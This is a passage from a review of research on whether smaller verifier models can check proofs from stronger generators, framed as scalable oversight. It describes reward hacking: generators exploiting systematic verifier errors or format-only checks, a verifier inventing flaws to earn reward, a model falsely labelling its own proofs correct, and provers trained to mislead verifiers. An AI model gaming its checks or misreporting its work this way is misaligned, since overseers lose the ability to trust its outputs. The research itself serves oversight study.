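3. The proof receives the lowest score that any analysis gave it, if enough analyses with that score survive the check.
4. If no reported flaw survives, the proof receives full marks. Unclear cases go to an expert or out of the dataset.

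This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks.

Confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding it, so an overseer might recognise an error they could never have found themselves. This is encouraging for oversight. Repeating the analysis also helps with errors that the verifier seldom notices. If each analysis has a one in twenty chance of catching a flaw, 64 independent analyses have a 96% chance of catching it at least once.

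But if the verifier always misses a certain kind of flaw, the procedure gives full marks to proofs that contain it, and the next verifier learns to accept them. Shao and colleagues could check for this problem because experts could still judge the proofs, but nobody could do the same for work too hard for any expert to assess.

The verifier in this project was the same size as the generator. Both came from the same base model, and the generator started each round as a copy of the verifier. This was one leading laboratory's choice for building a proof verifier, and it doesn't show that a smaller one would have failed.

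### Search against a verifier

Best-of-n can exploit a verifier's weaknesses only to a limited extent, because the verifier can choose only from the n solutions the generator writes. If one in 10,000 of the generator's solutions exploits a flaw in the verifier, best-of-16 will submit such a solution at most 0.16% of the time.

Search puts more pressure on the verifier, because the verifier also decides which partial solutions the generator continues. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and verifiers built from the same models. At every step the generator wrote eight times as many candidate partial solutions as would be kept, and the verifier chose which to keep. One type of verifier estimated whether a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and the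 other judged whether its steps were correct.

The table shows the coverage of search minus that of ordinary repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath at each difficulty level of MATH. Each comparison uses the same number of finished solutions for both methods.

| Verifier | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
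| Outcome | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Process | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Search helped at every difficulty level with one solution, but with 32 it did worse than unguided repeated sampling at every level, and the loss was generally larger on harder problems. On MATH as a whole, repeated sampling overtook search with the outcome verifier at only four solutions.

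The main cause was that the verifier threw away good partial solutions. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with the outcome verifier, the generator had produced a usable partial solution at every step, but at some step the verifier kept none of them. Giving the verifier more candidates hardly helped. In a test of the first step alone, raising the number of candidates improved the verifier's chance of keeping a usable one only slightly, and sometimes reduced it. (Yu and colleagues counted a partial solution as usable if any of several continuations reached the right answer, so some may have been usable only by luck.)

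Unfamiliar problems made the losses worse. When the models trained without Level 5 problems, the outcome verifier's deficit on that level grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points. The process verifier's deficit, already large, grew by only 1.3 points.

The experiment shows that a verifier that improves coverage when used lightly can reduce it when search relies on the verifier more heavily. It does not establish that search lowers the accuracy of submitted answers, because a system still has to pick one of the 32 solutions. Search could produce a pool that covers fewer problems but contains a larger share of correct solutions, which would make the final choice easier. All the verifiers were as large as their generators, so the experiment cannot show whether a larger one would have delayed the reversal.

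### Training against a verifier

When Hou used the same corrupted checker for training and for selection, the corruption harmed training less than selection, although training a generator on a verifier's scores could exploit the verifier's errors much more than search does.

The generator was again the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, working on GSM8K. It wrote eight solutions for each question, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. After 80 steps with a perfect checker, accuracy on a single solution rose from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of the checker's verdicts flipped, two training runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%.

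The table shows how much of the gain from a perfect checker a faulty checker kept. For selection, the gain is how much best-of-32 improves on a single solution.

| Checker | Gain kept in selection | Gain kept in training (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 57% | 91% and 106% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 14% | 61% and 83% |
| Checks only the format | Under 1% | 30% and 16% |

The training figures in the middle row come from a different set of questions and an earlier point in training. Hou also trained with the perfect checker only once on the main test, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

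Random verifier errors do less harm in training than in best-of-n selection because they average out. With 10% of verdicts flipped, a correct solution gets an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one gets 0.1, so over thousands of solutions the generator still learns which kind is better. Selection picks only one answer per question, and a single flipped verdict on a wrong solution can cause that solution to be picked.

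Hou argues that the training method exactly removes the average effect of the flips because it rescales the rewards within each group of eight. This is slightly too strong, since the spread used for rescaling also includes the noise. But the main result doesn't depend on this claim, and it is encouraging for oversight that uses little compute, because a verifier too unreliable to pick answers may still be accurate enough to train a generator.

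Real verifiers make systematic errors, however, and a generator can learn to exploit them. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of ordinary wrong ones, but always accepts wrong solutions that contain a certain trick. If 1% of wrong solutions contain the trick, the false positive rate is 10.9%, which looks harmless. But if the generator receives a reward of 1 for each accepted solution, the trick earns 1 on average, while a correct solution earns 0.9. A generator that fully maximised its reward would use the trick every time, and the false positive rate would rise to 100%.

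The format-only checker is a mild example of this. The trained generator followed the format 97% of the time and so received nearly the maximum reward, but its accuracy reached only 26.0% in one run and 22.5% in the other. The Math-Shepherd verifier also fell behind majority voting after its generator was trained on its scores.

Developers take precautions against such exploitation. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a proof-writing model, SU-01, with DeepSeekMath-V2 as the verifier. They checked each proof for stray formatting markers and severe repetition before sending it to the verifier, and replaced any proof that had either with a fallback answer. Otherwise, the model might have earned rewards by confusing the verifier.

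Shao and colleagues found a similar weakness in the verifier's training. The verifier could earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score even if it made up the flaws it reported. They added a second check on whether reported flaws were real, and the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by that check, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The accuracy of its scores stayed the same, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

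They also retrained the verifier as the generator improved, using the new generator's proofs. This is a plausible way to deal with optimisation pressure, but it requires the verifier to keep learning. A small verifier trained only once would not have this protection.

### When a right answer comes with a bad argument

A right answer is good evidence of sound reasoning on easy problems, as Brown and colleagues found on GSM8K, but weaker evidence on olympiad problems. Li and colleagues started from a 30-billion-parameter model, which scored 69.3% on an olympiad benchmark that checks only final answers. On olympiad proofs, it scored 33.8% on the basic set and 6.2% on the advanced one. The benchmarks contain different problems, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a difference this large suggests that the model often found answers it could not justify.

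A verifier trained on final answers can learn to accept bad arguments. Shao and colleagues report that models trained this way often declare proofs valid despite obvious logical flaws. This matters more for oversight than a few wrong answers on a benchmark, because many important tasks have no short answer to compare.

Best-of-n can still work when the verifier grades whole proofs. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had verifiers choose among 16 proofs, marked out of 7. A verifier that only judged proofs right or wrong chose proofs averaging 2.48. A more detailed grader chose proofs averaging 4.14, and choosing by human marks gave 4.62. The detailed grader therefore achieved 78% of the improvement that human marks gave over right-or-wrong judgments.

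### How large a proof verifier has to be

Kong and colleagues tested frontier and open models on 888 machine-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 78.9% of valid proofs and 26.7% of invalid ones. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a 35-billion-parameter model, accepted 95.2% of valid proofs and 61.3% of invalid ones. By the odds formula, the odds that a proof is valid rise by a factor of 3.0 when GPT-5.5 accepts it and 1.6 when the smaller model does.

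A frontier model was not necessarily a better verifier, though. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote more than twice as many successful proofs as Intern-S2-Preview-35B, but it accepted 62.1% of invalid proofs, so its acceptance was no stronger evidence that a proof was valid than Intern-S2-Preview-35B's.

Kong and colleagues then trained the 35-billion-parameter model on the expert annotations, rewarding it for sound explanations as well as correct verdicts. The final version checked each proof eight times and accepted it only if all eight verdicts were positive. The next table gives its results on 94 proofs it had not trained on.

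| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, untrained | 76.1% | 48.4% | 1.6 |
| 35B, trained, one check | 81.4% | 23.0% | 3.5 |
| 35B, trained, eight checks | 79.4% | 15.0% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 63.2% | 20.0% | 3.2 |

With eight checks, the trained verifier would bring a generator that is right half the time to a precision ceiling of 84%, compared with 76% for GPT-5.5. This is the strongest result for small proof verifiers because leading models wrote some of the proofs. If it holds more widely, a specialist model can judge proofs better than a general model that is much better at writing them.

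The small verifier's lead over GPT-5.5 with only one check is too small for a test of 94 proofs to measure. Some of the test problems may also have appeared in training with different proofs. The verifier also needed larger models for its training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 checked repaired proofs for its training set, and a 120-billion-parameter model scored its explanations.

Proving ability also seems to matter. On 31 doctoral-level problems, Kong and colleagues compared how well 11 models wrote proofs with how well they judged them. Better provers rejected more invalid proofs for sound reasons, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation between proving ability and overall judging performance was only 0.21, because some strong provers rejected valid proofs over trivial omissions. The first correlation is more relevant to best-of-n, which depends mainly on rejecting invalid proofs.

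### Can better prompts replace a larger verifier?

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared four open models (20 to 122 billion parameters) to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifiers of olympiad proofs. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini. Nearly all the difference came from flawed proofs, which the smaller models accepted 13.3 points more often. The smaller models were also less consistent when they judged the same proof again.

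The smaller models often accepted a flawed proof by repeating its faulty reasoning or by silently filling in a missing step. Naik and colleagues used an AI coding agent to search for prompts that would prevent this. One prompt tells the verifier to repair the proof and reject it if it needed any real repair, so a gap the verifier fills in becomes a reason to reject the proof.

At least one of 12 such prompts led the 120-billion-parameter model to the actual error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs. The 20-billion-parameter model also flagged errors in 137, but only about 85% of the errors it reported matched those on record. These prompts also made the models reject too many valid proofs, so the final system used a more balanced set, made 12 calls per proof and accepted a proof only if at least eight calls accepted it. On one dataset, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%,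 above both frontier models.

Naik and colleagues conclude that frontier models are not essential for checking proofs, and the evidence from these datasets supports them. The saving in compute is less certain, since 12 calls to a 35-billion-parameter model take as much computation as one call of the same length to a 420-billion-parameter model, if both use all their parameters. The search for prompts also relied on proofs with known verdicts, so it still needed labels.

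Training has brought even smaller models close to this level. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), training raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 70.7% to 83.8%, and taking the majority of five verdicts raised it to 88.1%. A 235-billion-parameter model without this training reached 81.8%, GPT-5 reached 89.3% and human judges reached 90.4%. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes a trained 8-billion-parameter verifier as competitive with closed commercial models, and its 32-billion-parameter version reached 82.4% on a different test.

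Ospanov and colleagues report less favourable results. None of the 20 models they tested agreed with the expert marks as closely as the experts agreed with one another. Their test covers only six problems, and models must find planted errors and decide how many marks to deduct for each, rather than only accept or reject a proof. Small models may therefore be close to frontier models at accepting or rejecting proofs, even if neither can reliably replace an expert's detailed assessment.

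### A small model that checks its own proofs

SU-01 shows how much a small model can achieve by checking and correcting its own work. It has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. To solve a hard problem, it drafts a proof, revises it, reports any errors and decides whether to accept the proof or revise it again. It repeats the checks and revisions until the proof passes consistently or the budget runs out.

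This raised its score on a set of olympiad proof problems from 57.6% to 70.2%. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it scored 21 points with a single attempt and 35, enough for a gold medal, with repeated checking. An automatic system marked the single attempt, and human experts marked the result with repeated checking. On another olympiad, the median check took about 29,000 tokens, compared with 106,000 for the median first draft, so checking a solution used much less compute than writing one.

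The improvement reflects more attempts and revisions as well as better checking, so it does not isolate the verifier's effect. It is still notable because models tend to evaluate their own work poorly. Shao and colleagues found that their generator often labeled its own proofs correct when a separate verifier easily found flaws in them, until they trained it to assess its work honestly.

SU-01 is weaker evidence that a small model can oversee a large one, because in its case the stronger model supervised the weaker one. It learned to check proofs from examples that a larger model had written, and the final stage of its training used rewards from DeepSeekMath-V2, a verifier built on a larger base model. That stage raised its score on the hardest proofs from 25.2% to 38.1%. The result shows that a developer can train a small model to check proofs well once a strong verifier exists, but oversight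 of the strongest models would have to start without such a verifier.

### Work that a weaker model can follow

Experiments on verifier size usually treat the generator's solutions as fixed. A developer could also make the solutions easier to check, which would let a small verifier oversee a stronger generator than it otherwise could.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how useful the written reasoning of 12 models was to much weaker ones. They cut correct solutions off at different points and had models with 1 and 3.8 billion parameters finish them. They treated reasoning as more legible when it led the weak models to the right answer more often.

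More accurate models tended to be less legible, but the trend was not strong. The correlation was −0.39, or only about −0.17 using the overall rankings alone. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but ranked eleventh for legibility. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the three or four most accurate and ranked first for legibility, so greater ability doesn't have to make reasoning harder to follow.

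Legibility also predicted how well weak models could check a model's solutions. On MATH, the 3.8-billion-parameter model raised fewer false alarms on solutions from more legible models, with correlations near 0.9. Roytburg and colleagues scored the checks with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards catching wrong solutions without flagging correct ones. When a larger model had planted the errors, weak checkers scored 0.93 on Kimi-K2-Thinking's solutions and 0.83 on GPT-OSS-120B's. On errors the models made themselves, the scores fell to 0.80 and 0.47.

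Part of that last difference may reflect harder problems, since the natural errors came from problems that most of the models failed. Tests with planted errors may still make a weak overseer look better than it is. The method also predicted little on graduate-level science questions once the researchers controlled for length. A weak model can follow a written calculation but can't check a scientific fact it doesn't know.

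None of the three reward models tested gave higher scores to more legible reasoning. A developer who trains a generator on such scores should not expect its reasoning to become easier to check.

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues used prover-verifier games to make language models' solutions more legible. In these games, a weak verifier learns to reject wrong solutions from a stronger model, the prover, that is trained to mislead it. Ordinary best-of-n experiments don't include such deliberately misleading solutions. An honest prover is also trained to convince the verifier, which encourages it to write solutions that a weaker model can check.

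The prover may become less accurate because it has to satisfy the verifier as well as solve the problem. SU-01 showed a related trade-off during training. When Li and colleagues first taught the model to write careful proofs, its score on final answers fell from 69.2% to 59.8%, while its score on basic proofs rose from 33.8% to 57.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised the two scores to 77.2% and 76.7%, so the initial loss was temporary. However, they were training for rigour and did not test whether a smaller model could check the proofs more easily.

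### How oversight fails as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger model. Each has a general ability rating on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. In ordinary Elo, a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score about 9%.

In one model of oversight, a system's skill at a given task stays flat while the system is too weak to do the task at all, then rises with general ability, and levels off once the system has mastered the task. An overseer on the upper plateau could therefore keep up with a much more capable model. The optimistic case for checking mathematics is that judging a written proof becomes easy at some level of ability, so further improvements in the generator would matter less. The finding that stronger generators make errors that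 are harder to catch suggests that the verifiers in those experiments had not reached this plateau.

The paper also considers nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps are individually safer, but each one adds a chance of failure. If two independent steps each succeed 72% of the time, the chain succeeds only 52% of the time.

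For a total gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates in four games were:

| Game | Success of nested oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further when the model under oversight was stronger. They come from curves fitted to the games, none of which involves ranking mathematical solutions. The best-of-n experiments also don't rate their generators and verifiers on the scale used for the games, so a size ratio of 0.1 could mean a gap well below or well above 400 points. The large difference between debate and the other games suggests that the task matters as much as the gap. A verifier can inspect the whole argument of a written proof, whereas a player in Mafia can hide facts that the overseer needs.
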